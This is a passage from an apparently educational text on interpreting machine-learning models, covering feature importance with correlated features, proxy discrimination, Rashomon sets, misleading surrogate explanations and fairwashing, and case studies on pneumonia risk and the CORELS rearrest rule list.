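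The most direct remedy is to delete correlated features as a group. For missed payments and savings, this gives the correct total of 275 refusals. But it doesn't show how much each feature contributes, and someone has to decide which features belong together. If the group is large, deletion may leave little except the default rule, as it does here.

Reporting every pair avoids choosing the groups in advance. With 30 features, there are 435 pairs, which is manageable for rule deletion because each test only requires running a shorter rule set. Testing pairs can still miss cases where three or more features back each other up. If 100 people each match three refusal rules, and each rule tests a different feature, deleting the rules for any two features still leaves all 100 refused. Testing every group would catch this, but 30 features form more than a billion groups.

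Hooker and Mentch recommend removing pairs of features and then training the model again. The mathematics of a linear model shows why pairs are necessary. If a feature has weight β, removing it and refitting raises the average squared error by roughly

β² × (the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict).

If two features each have a weight of 1 and a variance of 1, have a correlation of 0.9, and are unrelated to the rest of the data, each can predict 0.9² = 81 per cent of the other's variance. Removing either one therefore adds only 0.19 to the error. Removing both adds the variance of their sum, 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. The two single effects add up to 0.38, a tenth of the joint effect. As with the loan list, no measure of one feature at a time reveals the joint effect.

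Refitting avoids unrealistic cases, but it requires training a new model for each feature or pair, and that model may use the remaining features differently. The choice of method can greatly change the result. In a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, temperature ranked as important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant when Hooker and Mentch shuffled it and then retrained the forest.

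To calculate *conditional importance*, Strobl and colleagues keep the original model but shuffle a feature only among cases that are similar on the features correlated with it. They group similar cases into cells, using the values at which each tree splits those correlated features as boundaries. In their simulation, this made the importance of X1 and X2 almost equal to that of X5 and X6, as it should be given their weights. It also lowered the scores of X3 and X4, though these remained somewhat too high.

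In the loan list, shuffling missed payments among all applicants changes 375 decisions on average. Shuffling them only among people with the same savings changes 135, because nine out of ten people in each savings group have the same payment record. The corresponding figures for savings are 125 and 45.

Conditional shuffling therefore creates fewer unrealistic cases, but it measures what a feature adds to the information in the others. If everyone with a missed payment had low savings and no one else did, shuffling either feature within groups defined by the other would change nothing, so neither would have any conditional importance. Both scores would be correct, but anyone who removed both features because of these scores would lose a great deal of information. The method also requires enough cases in each cell, or a reliable estimate of how the features depend on one another.

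*Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) generalises this approach by letting the user choose a set of variables, G. The method replaces a feature with random values that keep its relationship with G, then measures the rise in the model's error. This is equivalent to ordinary shuffling if G is empty, and gives the full conditional importance if G contains all the other features. G can also include variables that the model was not trained on.

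This makes it possible to trace indirect influences. In one simulation with 100,000 cases, X1 affected X2, which affected X3, and X1 also affected X4. Only X3 and X4 directly affected the outcome, and the fitted linear model gave X1 and X2 weights of almost zero. Ordinary shuffling therefore showed no importance for X1. But when the replacement values for X3 and X4 preserved their relationship with X1, both features became less important, which showed that some of their importance came from information they shared with X1.

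The researchers then asked whether X2 could account for all of X1's influence. This matters if X1 is a feature such as sex and X2 is a legitimate ground for a decision. When they preserved the relationship with X2 first and then added X1, X3's importance didn't change, but X4's fell further. X1 therefore had an influence through X4 that X2 couldn't explain.

In the second simulation, a hidden variable C affected the outcome and two of the three features, X2 and X3. The model had no access to C and gave X3 a weight of 0.67, even though X3 was related to the outcome only through C. X3's importance fell to zero when measured relative to C. Changing X3 would still change the model's prediction, but X3 was useful to the model only as a source of information about C.

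Both simulations agree with the theory, but their linear relationships and normally distributed noise make it unusually easy to generate suitable replacement values. König and colleagues warn that generating them is difficult with many continuous features. They also warn that a score of zero is hard to interpret, because it can mean either that the feature has nothing to add or that the model has failed to learn what the feature adds.

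### When a feature acts as a proxy

Correlation matters especially when a lender isn't allowed to use some feature. Suppose the law forbids the lender to consider savings, so we delete the savings rules. Under the remaining rules, the lender refuses unemployed people with a missed payment, sends employed people with a missed payment to review and approves everyone else. It still refuses 225 of the 500 people with low savings (45 per cent), but only 25 of the other 500 (5 per cent), so it is unclear whether the lender has stopped using savings.

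Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, say that a model makes *proxy use* of a protected feature when a calculation inside the model is strongly associated with that feature and the result influences the model's output. In their examples, if a bank lends only in mostly white districts, its test of the applicant's district is a proxy for race. If the bank chooses districts in a way unrelated to race, there is no proxy use, even though someone could still predict race from applicants' full postal codes.

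For this reason, the association has to work in both directions. The calculation must predict the protected feature, and the protected feature must predict the calculation. If X is the result of the calculation and Z is the protected feature, the strength of the association is

1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X, Z).

H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once we know Z, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for unrelated variables. Missed payments and low savings agree in 900 of the 1,000 applicants. Knowing either one leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other, and the joint uncertainty is 1.47 bits. The association is therefore 1 − 0.94 / 1.47, or about 0.36.

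Datta and colleagues measure the calculation's influence by replacing its result for one random person with its result for another and finding the probability that the output changes. When the calculation tests a single feature, this probability is the average share of decisions that shuffling the feature would change. In the shortened list, everyone's class depends on missed payments, and a random replacement differs from the original half the time, so the influence is 0.50.

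The list then uses missed payments as a proxy if both thresholds are 0.3, but not if the association must be at least 0.5. Even when a proxy exceeds both thresholds, the definition deliberately leaves people to judge whether its use is acceptable. A lender might argue, for example, that missed payments are a legitimate reason to refuse a loan.

Comparing outcomes between groups can miss proxy use. In another of their examples, a bank uses postal districts to favour white applicants but also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and are unlikely to accept. These offers remove the association between race and the bank's decisions. The test that identifies mostly white districts is still in the model and influences the output, so the definition counts it as proxy use.

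Such a test requires looking inside the model. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four properties that seem reasonable. For example, a model that uses a protected feature directly should still count as using it if a perfect predictor replaces the feature, and a model whose inputs are unrelated to the protected feature should never count as using it. Their definition therefore depends on how the model is written, as the result of rule deletion does, so two models that make identical decisions can differ in whether they contain proxy use.

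Datta and colleagues' detection algorithm checks each calculation in a model and reports those that exceed both thresholds. A second procedure repairs the model by removing the proxy uses that a person has judged unacceptable. In tests on models learned from social data sets, the tools found and repaired violations. This supports the tools as a practical way to check a model for proxies that meet the definition, but the definition doesn't cover every form of indirect discrimination.

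The algorithm can miss a large influence that is spread over many expressions, because the influence of each one may be too small to exceed the threshold. Datta and colleagues suggest testing collections of expressions, which would require a much larger search. A rule set with ten weak proxies for savings presents the same difficulty, since deleting any one of them may change almost nothing even if deleting all ten changes many decisions.

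## Accurate rule sets that leave out a feature the model uses

A rule set may match a model's predictions closely without mentioning a feature that the model relies on, because the rules can use a correlated feature instead. Deleting rules can't reveal this omission.

### The loan decisions without missed payments

Suppose the lender keeps the loan list secret, and an analyst tries to reconstruct it from the 1,000 decisions. The analyst knows each applicant's savings and employment, but not whether they missed a payment. The most accurate approach is to give each of the four groups its most common decision.

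| Low savings | Employed | Lender's decisions | New rule | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 250 refuse | refuse | 250 of 250 |
| yes | yes | 225 review, 25 approve | review | 225 of 250 |
| no | no | 225 approve, 25 refuse | approve | 225 of 250 |
| no | yes | 225 approve, 25 review | approve | 225 of 250 |

Two rules and a default are enough to express this:

1. If the applicant has low savings and is not employed, refuse.
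2. If the applicant has low savings and is employed, review.
3. Otherwise, approve (default).

This is the refitted set described earlier among the ways of removing a feature. Its decisions match the lender's for 925 of the 1,000 applicants, with 250 refusals, 250 reviews and 500 approvals, whereas deleting the missed-payment rules from the lender's own list left no reviews. The lender does use missed payments, and its only review rule doesn't mention savings, but the analyst would conclude from the refitted set that missed payments play no part and that low savings send people to review.

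Deletion makes the error look worse. Both of the analyst's rules mention savings, so deleting the savings rules changes 500 decisions, compared with 25 for the lender's list. Deleting the rules that mention missed payments changes 0 decisions for the analyst's rules and 275 for the lender's list.

All 75 disagreements concern the 100 applicants who have a missed payment or low savings, but not both. The new set matches the model on only 25 of these applicants but on all the others. Its overall fidelity is high because so few applicants are in this group.

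A second analyst, who knows about missed payments and employment but not savings, can do even better. The rules "if missed payment and not employed, refuse" and "if missed payment and employed, review", with approval as the default, match the lender's decisions on 975 applicants.

### Near-optimal rule sets and model reliance

The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models of a given kind that perform nearly as well as the best one.

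Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, developed ways to study this collection for rule sets in which every rule concludes the same class. They give a rule set R the score

f(R) = share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is a penalty for length and lower scores are better. The Rashomon set contains every rule set with a score below a chosen limit. To measure how much a rule set relies on a feature, they swap the first and second halves of the feature's column in the data. This keeps the same values but gives them to the wrong cases. (It works only if the order of the cases is unrelated to the feature.) The *model reliance* is then

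score after the swap / original score.

A value of 1 means the swap makes no difference. With λ = 0.1, the first analyst's rules have an original score of 0.075 + 0.2 = 0.275. If savings values are reassigned to applicants at random, the rules are wrong half the time on average, so the score rises to 0.7 and the reliance on savings is 0.7 / 0.275, or about 2.5. The reliance on missed payments is 1. For the second analyst's rules, the reliance on missed payments is 0.7 / 0.225, or about 3.1, and the reliance on savings is 1. Across just these two sets, the reliance on missed payments ranges from 1 to about 3.1.

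For each feature, Ciaperoni and colleagues report the lowest and highest reliance across the whole Rashomon set. A lowest value of 1 means at least one near-optimal set does not need the feature. They also report the share of rule sets that include each feature, because two features can have the same range even when one appears in most of the sets and the other in only a few.

Some Rashomon sets in the experiments had about 100 million members, which makes them difficult to examine in full. The program therefore draws a sample in which every member has nearly the same chance of selection. It picks about half of the candidate rules at random and keeps only the rule sets that contain an even number of them (or, with equal probability, an odd number). Each such condition removes roughly half of the Rashomon set, so ten conditions leave about one member in a thousand. The program lists the remaining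 members and draws one at random. If some members were much more likely to be selected than others, the feature frequencies might reflect which rule sets an algorithm tends to find first.

The same idea can be used to estimate the collection's size, by multiplying the number of remaining members by the number of equal parts. In a small test on credit data, the estimate was 2,810 and the true number was 2,807. A faster method, which builds rule sets from sampled fragments, gave 2,465.

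The feature-importance experiment used records of 6,489 defendants, with 15 yes-or-no features and a label for whether each person reoffended within two years. The Rashomon set had 2,003 members, and samples of 400 gave ranges of reliance and frequencies close to those of the full set. This is good evidence for the sampling method, but "near-optimal" is a generous description of some of these models. In one Rashomon set that Ciaperoni and colleagues show for the same data, accuracy runs from 56 to 65 per cent. Always predicting the more common outcome would be right about 55 per cent of the time, so the weakest models barely improve on that. Differences in the features these models use are therefore less surprising than they would be if all the models predicted well.

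The bachelor's thesis *Exploring the Rashomon set using rule lists* (van Keulen, 2025) reports how often features appeared in rule lists produced by running the CORELS algorithm thousands of times on different samples from five data sets. Removing duplicates within each of five training sets left 8,858 rule lists for a bank's marketing records and 5,564 for SUSY, a particle physics data set. In SUSY, nearly all the lists were within 0.4 percentage points of the best accuracy, and the same nine features dominated. In the bank data, two features appeared in most lists, while many others appeared less often and could replace one another.

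Some of this variety is overstated because the thesis counts each threshold as a separate feature. For example, "call lasted at least 222 seconds" and "call lasted less than 146 seconds" count as two features, but a list that swaps one for the other still relies on the length of the call. For rule deletion, it would make more sense to treat all thresholds on the same quantity as one feature.

Both studies learned rules from the true outcomes. If we replace those outcomes with a model's outputs, the Rashomon set contains every rule set that imitates the model well. The model may still use a feature that some of these rule sets omit, as it does with missed payments in the loan example.

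### Similar predictions from different features

Mairhöfer and colleagues tested whether models that imitate a random forest's predictions also use the same features as the forest. They applied 12 methods to forests of 500 trees in 11 simulations, each repeated 100 times, and on 67 real data sets. Some methods couldn't handle every task because their software supports only numerical outcomes.

Their measure of disagreement in feature use is the proportion of features that the surrogate uses and a tree doesn't, or the reverse, averaged over the trees in the forest. Suppose the features are savings, employment and missed payments, and the surrogate uses only savings and employment. A tree that uses missed payments and employment differs from it on two of the three features, and a tree that uses all three differs on one. If half of the forest's trees are of each kind, the disagreement is (2/3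 + 1/3) / 2 = 1/2.

The table shows which model came closest to the forest on each measure, for the tasks where they name a clear winner on both.

| Task | Closest predictions | Closest feature use |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with two subgroups | SIRUS | Most representative tree |
| Simulation with exponential effects | Node Harvest | Most representative tree |
| XOR simulation | RuleFit | Most representative tree |
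| Digit recognition | Most representative tree | Most representative tree |
| Digit recognition with irrelevant features | Ordinary decision tree | Most representative tree |
| Real data, numerical outcomes | SLIM | Most representative tree |
| Real data, classes | inTrees | Most representative tree |

The *most representative tree* is the tree in the forest that differs least, on average, from the others. As expected, it matches the forest's feature use, since it comes from the forest and the method selects it partly for this similarity. But it was the worst at matching the forest's predictions in the simulations with subgroups and exponential effects. In the XOR simulation, RuleFit came closest to the forest's predictions but had low agreement with its feature use. SLIM, which fits a separate straight-line model at each end point of a tree, came closest to the predictions on 23 of the 28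 real data sets with numerical outcomes.

The ordinary decision tree in the fifth row was trained on the true classes, not on the forest's outputs, yet it matched those outputs better than any surrogate did. Two models can therefore agree because they were trained on the same data, even if neither describes how the other works.

The study is limited evidence about omitted features. Most of its results rank the methods without showing how close even the best one came. In one simulation, ten methods had zero disagreement, but there were only two features and the forest used both, so few disagreements were possible. The measure also records only whether a model uses a feature. It treats a surrogate that tests missed payments once, in a rule that rarely applies, the same as one that uses them for most decisions.

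The simulations also did not test strong proxies. The simulation designed for correlated features used a correlation of only 0.3 within groups of five. On the real data, the most representative tree did best when there were few features and no strong correlations between numerical features, which suggests that feature use is harder to reproduce when features can replace each other.

Mairhöfer and colleagues also judge explanations by whether they avoid irrelevant features, which can conflict with describing the model accurately. In the simulation with exponential effects, the most representative tree used all 92 irrelevant features as well as the eight relevant ones, so it is a bad guide to what affects the outcome. But if a forest tests irrelevant features, a description of the forest should mention them, and a surrogate that leaves them out makes the forest look better than it is.

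### Explanations that hide a feature deliberately

If several rule sets imitate a model equally well, whoever provides the explanation can choose one that omits an embarrassing feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that this can happen even when the explanation has perfect fidelity. Their example has two features that are always equal, one acceptable and one prohibited. The model predicts 1 when the prohibited feature is at least zero. The explanation applies the same test to the acceptable feature, so it agrees with the model on every case that can occur.

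They also show when a misleading explanation must exist if the correlation is imperfect. Let

- e be the error of the best explanation that may use any feature;
- r be the error of the best acceptable model, however complex, in imitating the original;
- a be the extra error from requiring the explanation of that acceptable model to be acceptable too.

Then an acceptable explanation exists that disagrees with the original model on at most

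e + 2r + a

of the cases. The r counts twice because the proof goes from the original model to the acceptable one and back. If e is 1 per cent, r is 2 per cent and a is 0.5 per cent, the limit is 5.5 per cent. Anyone who accepts explanations with 94 per cent fidelity could therefore receive one that hides the prohibited feature. The true error can be lower. For the first analyst's rules, e and a are zero and r is 7.5 per cent, so the limit is 15 per cent, twice the actual error.

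Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such explanations fool people, using records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students all rejected race and gender. Their top choices were previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

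The researchers then built a rule set that used race and gender but neither of the students' preferred features. It was 83 per cent accurate. They treated this rule set as a secret model and created three explanations of it, each also a rule set. To leave out a feature, they removed every condition on it from the list of candidates before the search began. To include the preferred features, they added a reward for each one that appeared.

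Finally, they showed 41 of the students either the model itself or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Preferred features | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
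| Third explanation | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The third explanation would also mislead someone who used rule deletion, since it contains no rules on race or gender.

Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 10 and 70 per cent is too large for the small groups alone to explain. The students' written reasons also referred mainly to race and gender. The instructions had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently didn't help much. Because the researchers built the model to be objectionable, the experiment shows that people can be misled in this way, but not how often they are.

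Fairwashing means using an explanation to make an unfair model look fair. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced LaundryML, an algorithm that generates many possible rule lists and selects among them for both fairness and fidelity to the model. The paper applied it to explanations of whole models and of single decisions, and reports that the approach was feasible in experiments on real data.

A surrogate can agree with a model on most cases and still understate the gap between groups. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate with 95 per cent fidelity can disagree on 10 of these 200 people. If it refuses five of the approved men and approves five of the refused women, its approval rates are 55 and 45 per cent, and the gap is only 10 points. At 90 per cent fidelity, the gap can disappear. For two groups of equal size, a surrogate that disagrees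 on a share d of all cases can understate the gap by up to 2d. Whether a short rule list can come close to this limit depends on the features available, so LaundryML has to search for one that does.

Ciaperoni and colleagues use a similar search for a better purpose, to find a fairer rule set. From 1,409 near-optimal rule sets for the reoffending data, they keep the fairest quarter by some measure, then choose the one with the best score. If the court uses this rule set to make decisions, those decisions are fairer by that measure, but if the rule set only explains another model, choosing it doesn't change that model's decisions.

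A provider can also choose which explanation to give for a single decision. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that belonging to that group would have secured the loan, or it could say instead that doubling their income would have. The second explanation hides the discrimination, so the applicant loses the chance to contest it. Both explanations may be true of the model, so checking that the second is correct would not reveal what it leaves out.

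Later work suggests that fairwashing is hard to detect. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that a misleading surrogate built for one group of people could also justify the model's later decisions about others, so testing it on new cases may not expose it. They also found that a misleading surrogate can work for models other than the one it was built to explain.

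They propose measuring the risk by the range of unfairness among all surrogates with high fidelity. In the example of the 200 applicants, surrogates with 95 per cent fidelity could have gaps anywhere between 10 and 30 points, if the rules are flexible enough. A reported gap of 10 points would then make the model look as fair as the range allows. This would justify suspicion but wouldn't prove manipulation, because a provider searching honestly could also arrive at the edge of the range. A narrow range is more informative, since it means the provider had little freedom to distort the result.

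### Whether higher fidelity solves the problem

Requiring higher fidelity doesn't solve this problem if we measure fidelity only on ordinary applicants, as the loan example shows. The next table keeps the lender's list and the first analyst's rules the same, but varies how many of the 1,000 applicants have exactly one of the two problems, a missed payment or low savings. Half of the applicants still have a missed payment, half still have low savings, and half of every group is employed.

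| Applicants with exactly one problem | Fidelity, all applicants | Fidelity, applicants with exactly one problem | Fidelity if everyone has a missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 62.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 100 | 92.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 20 | 98.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | – | 50% |

With 20 such applicants, the analyst's rules are about as faithful as Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanations, and with none they are perfectly faithful. But the lender uses missed payments in the same way in every row. A higher threshold would reject the rules in the second row and accept them in the last, so it tests the correlation between the features as much as the quality of the explanation.

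Higher fidelity helps when the test includes the cases that distinguish the two features. The third column shows that the analyst's rules do badly on applicants with exactly one problem, however rare they are. This test fails only when the sample contains too few of these applicants. If one applicant in 1,000 has exactly one problem, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain one or none.

If we can run the model on new inputs, we don't need to find such people. We can run it twice on every applicant, once with a missed payment and once without, and leave the other features alone. A rule set that never mentions missed payments must give both versions the same class. Whenever the model gives them different classes, the rule set is wrong about at least one. Therefore, over all the paired inputs,

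fidelity ≤ 1 − (share of applicants whose class changes) / 2.

The lender's decision changes for 750 of the 1,000 applicants. The other 250 have low savings and no job, and the list refuses them either way. A rule set that leaves out missed payments therefore can't have a fidelity above 62.5 per cent on the paired inputs, and the analyst's rules reach that limit. This holds in every row of the table.

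A rule set that omits a feature can agree with the model on every possible input only if the model's output never depends on that feature. Perfect fidelity therefore rules out a hidden feature if it holds for all combinations of feature values, not just those in the data.

As with shuffling, some of the paired inputs may be unrealistic. This matters if we want to know how often the feature affects real decisions, because a model might respond to the feature only in impossible cases. The test also can't detect proxies for the feature.

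### Checks that need the original model

The checks differ in how much access to the model they require.

| Check | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Count a feature's rules, or delete them | The explanatory rule set only |
| Measure fidelity on recorded cases | The model's outputs for those cases |
| Measure fidelity where correlated features disagree | The same outputs, and the values of both features |
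| Compare all high-fidelity surrogates | The model's outputs for many cases |
| Run each case with two values of the feature | Permission to run the model on new inputs |
| Compare the features that the trees test | The inside of the model |

Nine of the 12 methods that Mairhöfer and colleagues compared learn only from the forest's predictions, so someone can use them without seeing the trees. But measuring whether the resulting surrogate uses the same features as the forest requires the trees. An outside auditor may therefore be able to build an explanation but not check it in this way.

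Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six more students explore different explanations of the bail model, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, close to the result for students who saw the model itself. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the calculations above, because a feature is harder to leave out of an explanation when people can ask about it.

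## Real data on pneumonia and reoffending

Unlike simulated data, hospital and court records don't come with a known answer. A surprising rule may reflect the illness, how doctors treat it, or how someone filled in a form, and the records often fit more than one explanation.

### The asthma rule

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh looked for pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die. They used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11 per cent of these patients died.

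One method selected sets of 90 to 427 rules from 738 candidates, with the size depending on how heavily the researchers penalised predicting survival for someone who died. Each set combined its rules' predictions in a vote weighted by rule strength, and the default prediction was death. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give as examples a rule that predicts low risk for patients under 23 with a blood oxygen reading above 47.5 and one that predicts high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60.

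Both papers list asthma among the features, but neither prints the rule that made the project famous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the project, reports that the rule learner found a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma. The paper attributes this to hospitals usually sending these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that learned this pattern could recommend sending home people who badly needed to be in hospital.

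Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose 10 per cent of patients without asthma die. With ordinary care, 20 per cent of patients with asthma would die, but intensive care reduces this to 6 per cent. If 90 per cent of patients with asthma receive intensive care, their recorded death rate is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 7.4 per cent. Asthma then predicts a lower risk, although it doubles the risk under ordinary care.

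"Asthma lowers risk" can therefore be true of the data and the model but false of the disease. Patients with asthma may have died less often, and the model may predict a lower risk when "asthma" is entered, even if asthma itself doesn't help people survive pneumonia. Deleting the rule and running the remaining set gives information only about the model.

The pattern has better support than the explanation. Caruana and colleagues found it again when they trained a new model on the same 14,199 patients, but they don't report how many patients with asthma went into intensive care or how many died. In a 2017 talk, *Transparent ML*, Caruana said that people with asthma also often seek care sooner. If early care helps explain the low death rate, part of the advantage already exists when the patient arrives and may remain if the patient is sent home, whereas if intensive care explains all of it,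 sending the patient home removes the advantage.

The original researchers knew that records of hospital patients were an imperfect guide to treatment at home. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that their rules actually predicted the risk of dying in hospital. Cooper and colleagues had to assume that patients with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, an assumption that may fail for asthma. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would test it, but they considered this unethical because some severely ill patients would have to stay at home. They suggested instead giving the prediction tool to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

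Later data dealt with part of the problem. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, studied 2,287 patients, some of whom never entered hospital. They counted deaths, severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care as bad outcomes. A patient who survived respiratory failure thanks to intensive care would therefore no longer look low-risk.

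Whether the asthma pattern is an error also depends on who uses the model. In the 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana argued that the unedited model suits a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to guide treatment. An insurer wants to predict outcomes under the usual care, which the records reflect.

### Removing a feature before or after training

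The new model is easier to edit than a neural network because it adds up separate terms:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Each term is a graph that shows how much one feature raises or lowers the score, and ten further terms cover pairs of features. Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing the asthma term after training, either by setting it to zero or by having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't change their average score.

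The alternative is to leave asthma out before training, but correlated features can then absorb its effect. Suppose a linear model subtracts 6 percentage points from the predicted risk of death for asthma and adds 2 for wheezing. Half of the patients who wheeze have asthma, compared with 5 per cent of the others. If we set the asthma weight to zero after training, wheezing still adds 2 points. If we leave asthma out and train the model again, using only wheezing, its weight becomes

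2 − 6 × (0.50 − 0.05) = −0.7.

Wheezing now appears slightly protective. The error now also affects patients who wheeze but don't have asthma, and who never received the special care that created the pattern.

Leaving asthma out of the pneumonia data might have no effect, because another feature counts how many of ten listed diseases a patient has, and asthma is one of the ten. Subtracting the number of other listed diseases the patient has from the count shows whether the patient has asthma. A logistic regression can do this subtraction through its weights. To reproduce an asthma weight of w, it adds w to the weight of the count and subtracts w from the weight of each of the other nine diseases. Removing asthma before training therefore doesn't change the predictions unless the training method penalises large weights or leaves out some of these features.

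The count also complicates editing. If we set the asthma term to zero, asthma still affects the score through the number of diseases. To remove its influence completely, we also have to recalculate the count without asthma.

Caruana and colleagues note that adding or removing features and retraining would change the graphs of correlated features. They don't report an experiment comparing removal before and after training, so the argument for editing after training depends on calculations like the one above. That argument is strong when the aim is to correct one feature without changing the others. Leaving the feature out before training means refitting the model, which serves a different purpose.

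Neither approach supplies the missing information about how patients with asthma fare at home. Setting the term to zero treats asthma as irrelevant, but Caruana and colleagues believe it greatly raises the risk for patients who aren't hospitalized. Redrawing the graph can reflect that belief, but an expert has to decide how much to raise the risk. Deleting the asthma rule from the 1990s rule set has the same limitation as setting the term to zero. It removes one vote for low risk, but the remaining low-risk rules may still outvote the high-risk ones.

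Caruana and colleagues list three possible repairs for neural networks: training without asthma patients, removing the asthma feature, or relabelling all asthma patients as deaths. They point out that relabelling would confuse receiving care with dying. The project still rejected its neural networks and chose logistic regression, because nobody could tell what other harmful patterns the networks had learned.

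This worry turned out to be reasonable. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, reports that the newer model also predicted a lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease. The rule learner had found no rules about either condition, so the researchers had no rule to delete and no warning of the problem. The abstract adds that the old neural network had probably learned these patterns too. This is an inference, which the researchers could have tested by running the network on every patient with and without each condition.

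Simpler models were almost as accurate as more complex ones on these data. When the eight original models each labelled between 10 and 60 per cent of patients as likely survivors, the share of those patients who died differed by less than one percentage point between models. The difference in accuracy was larger on another pneumonia data set. Caruana and colleagues report that the neural network there had a 0.86 probability of ranking a random patient who died above a random survivor, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

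In the hospital database, a zero could mean either a normal result or a test that nobody had done, and 91 per cent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. A zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors seldom order this test for patients who look healthy. If so, deleting the rules about the test would remove some of the doctors' judgement along with the laboratory result.

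### A rule list for predicting rearrest

The CORELS algorithm, described earlier, learned from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. All of them had received a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In the 6,907 records without missing data, 46 per cent of the defendants faced a new charge within two years. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* gives this list for predicting who would:

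1. If age = 18–20 and sex = male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if age = 21–23 and priors = 2–3, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if priors > 3, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no (default).

"Priors" are previous offences. Deleting the age rules (rules 1 and 2) leaves a single test, whether the defendant has more than three priors. The table gives the deciding rule in brackets.

| Defendants | Full list | Age rules deleted |
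|---|---|---|
| Men aged 18–20 with up to 3 priors | yes (1) | no (default) |
| Men aged 18–20 with more than 3 priors | yes (1) | yes (3) |
| Anyone aged 21–23 with 2 or 3 priors | yes (2) | no (default) |
| All others with more than 3 priors | yes (3) | yes (3) |
| All others | no (default) | no (default) |

We can work out these effects from the rules alone, without seeing the data. Deleting the age rules can change predictions only from yes to no, because every rule predicts yes. Predictions stay the same for everyone aged 24 or over and for women under 21. Deletion also removes sex from the list, because the only rule that uses it also uses age. Clamping everyone's age to 30 gives the same predictions as deletion, since it disables both age rules. Condition dropping can change predictions only from no to yes. It turns rule 1 into "if male, predict yes" and rule 2 into "if priors = 2–3,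 predict yes", so the list predicts yes for every man and for every woman with at least two priors.

For a close variant of the list, with "21–22" instead of "21–23" in rule 2, we can set a minimum on the accuracy lost by deleting two rules. CORELS found this variant by minimising the share of training cases misclassified plus a penalty of 0.005 per rule, and it proves that no other list built from the same candidate rules has a lower total. Deleting two rules lowers the penalty by 0.010, so it must raise the share misclassified by at least 0.010, or the shorter list would have a lower total. With 6,217 people in the training data, that means at least 63 more errors overall.

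We would need the data to find out how many people change class, how much accuracy falls beyond this minimum, and whether the same loss occurs for new defendants. We would also need it to check whether rule 3 is reliable for men aged 18 to 20, whom rule 1 used to classify. Even complete records wouldn't show that being young causes reoffending. The paper describes these lists as predictive models, not causal ones, and says they can't be used for policy-making.

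Race does not appear in the list. The researchers also ran the algorithm on ten overlapping parts of the data with race among the available features, and none of the resulting lists used it. This is evidence that race adds little to predictions already based on age, sex and priors, but it is limited because CORELS applies a penalty of 0.005 for each additional rule. A rule has to correct more than 31 errors overall to outweigh that penalty, so CORELS would leave out a race rule that corrected 30.

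A rule list that doesn't use race can still give different results for different racial groups. Black defendants in Broward County tend to be younger than white defendants, so the age rules may apply to them more often. Deleting those rules could narrow the gap in predictions, but priors are also correlated with race, so the overall effect would have to be measured on the data. The list also doesn't show how COMPAS works, because CORELS learned it from later charges, not from COMPAS scores.

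### Whether the COMPAS score depends on race

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica ran a regression that adjusted for age, sex and criminal history, and found that Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants. The score's error rates also differed between the groups. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, rejected each of these claims based on a different definition of fairness.

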